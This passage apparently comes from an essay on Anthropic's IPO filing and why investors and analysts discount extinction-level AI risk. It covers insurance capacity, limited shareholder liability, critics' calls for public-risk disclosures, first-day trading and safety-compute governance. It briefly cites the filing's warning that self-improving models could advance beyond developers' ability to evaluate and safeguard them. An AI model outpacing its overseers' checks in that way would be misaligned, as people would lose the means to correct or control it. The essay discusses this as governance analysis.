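Every consequence in the table happens while courts, customers and governments still exist. Extinction has no separate effect that anyone could enter in a company's accounts, so investors' view of the danger includes only harms short of extinction.

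Anthropic warns that there may be no single insurer with enough capacity to cover the losses from a catastrophic incident, and that the same could be true of "the insurance industry in the aggregate". Insurers can pay claims only from the money they hold, and they have little experience pricing AI risks. Once its insurance was exhausted, the company could pay victims only until its own funds ran out, which is the problem Jonathan Wiener calls underdeterrence.

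Shareholders' losses are also limited, because they can't lose more than they paid for their shares. Anthropic's market value was $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. The payments in Andrew Leigh's example imply that a life is worth $10 million. If courts awarded damages at that rate, Anthropic's shareholders would lose their whole investment at 175,000 deaths, and would lose no more than that if 8 billion people died.

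An investor who treats disasters of different sizes alike may look insensitive to scope, but isn't necessarily numb to the number of victims, because the law limits how much the investor can lose. People who own shares in many companies would lose more from a larger disaster, since it would also damage their other investments, but their losses would stop growing once all their investments were worthless.

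Translating AI risk into business terms can also turn a danger to humanity into something investors want. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's main plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. Yet Anthropic also warns in the filing that models which speed up AI research could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard" them. Shareholders therefore have reason to see slow progress as a business risk, even though someone worried about extinction may see fast progress as the greater risk.

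Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that Anthropic's IPO filing presents every harm from AI only as a possible cost to the company (*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, 2026). The company even warns investors that people may use its public statements about AI's dangers against it in court. The modern prospectus developed after the railway manias to tell investors how they could lose their money, so Chakravorti wants AI companies to write a second document about the risks to everyone else.

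Chakravorti runs a register of 103 AI risks, which gives him an interest in recommending something similar. His examples include people in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, doctors whose skills declined because they relied on AI, and Kenyan workers who had to label disturbing material. These harms have identifiable victims. A fuller account of public costs could list hundreds of such harms and still give extinction only one cautious sentence, because extinction risk has not yet produced victims or court cases.

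### The first day of trading

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the largest public offering in history. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that investors pushed the price 17% above what the first buyers had paid. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* describes a protester outside the company's headquarters with a sign that read "I urge you to urge me to stop", a line spoken on television by a comedian playing Amodei.

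The Business Times calls buying the shares "both perverse and sensible", because investors will live to enjoy the profits if the fears are exaggerated, and money will no longer matter if they are justified. Berezin reasoned the same way about nuclear war. Someone who accepts this argument can buy the shares whether they put the risk at 10% or at zero, so the successful sale is poor evidence that investors disbelieved the warning in the prospectus. It shows at most that enough of them were willing to buy despite the warning.

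Buying new shares from Anthropic helps pay for more powerful AI, whereas buying shares in an ordinary company in 2022 did nothing to make a nuclear war more likely. Someone who thinks this AI could kill everyone might reasonably refuse to help fund it, even if the shares look like a good investment. They might also buy the shares because they decide that their few thousand dollars will make no difference, or that a company worried about safety is the best one to fund. People who bought on the stock exchange paid earlier shareholders, not Anthropic, so their purchases affected its work only indirectly.

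### Neglect or a division of labour?

Analysts may not ask about extinction because it isn't their job. Clients pay them to predict revenue and compare companies, and extinction would make every share worthless, so considering it doesn't help with the comparison. Engineers, governments and independent evaluators are better placed to judge whether an AI system is safe. On this view, it isn't strange that nobody mentioned extinction at Sarma's meetings.

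This defence works only if somebody else is responsible for the danger and has enough information and power to deal with it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. It must also report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti complains that these reports describe the company's efforts, not the results. Amodei has offered to let independent evaluators work inside the company, which could fill part of the gap. When trading opened, he also promised to pace AI development for as long as safety required. Mowshowitz, however, reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will bring in the evaluators regardless, but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

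Investors can also make safety work harder for others. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic describes safety research as resource-intensive, with uncertain financial returns. In a sample week in July, the company used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety. A shareholder who asks only about revenue might reasonably want that percentage to fall. Such pressure may have little direct effect at Anthropic, since its seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, but the company will still need investors' goodwill whenever it wants to raise more money. Mills sees a growing conflict between Anthropic's commercial ambitions and its commitments to safety. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that this was "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences", not an ordinary technology risk.

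Investors have the weakest excuse for ignoring disasters that most people would survive. An engineered pandemic or a long failure of the electricity grid would fall between Malek's example, a faulty software update, and the end of humanity. The survivors would still need their pensions, the companies responsible could go bankrupt, and some investments would do much better than others. An analyst can therefore ask how large an accident a company could survive, who would pay the victims and what would make its directors stop training a model. The analyst doesn't need an opinion on whether AI will kill everyone to ask these questions, though the answers would also interest people who think it might.
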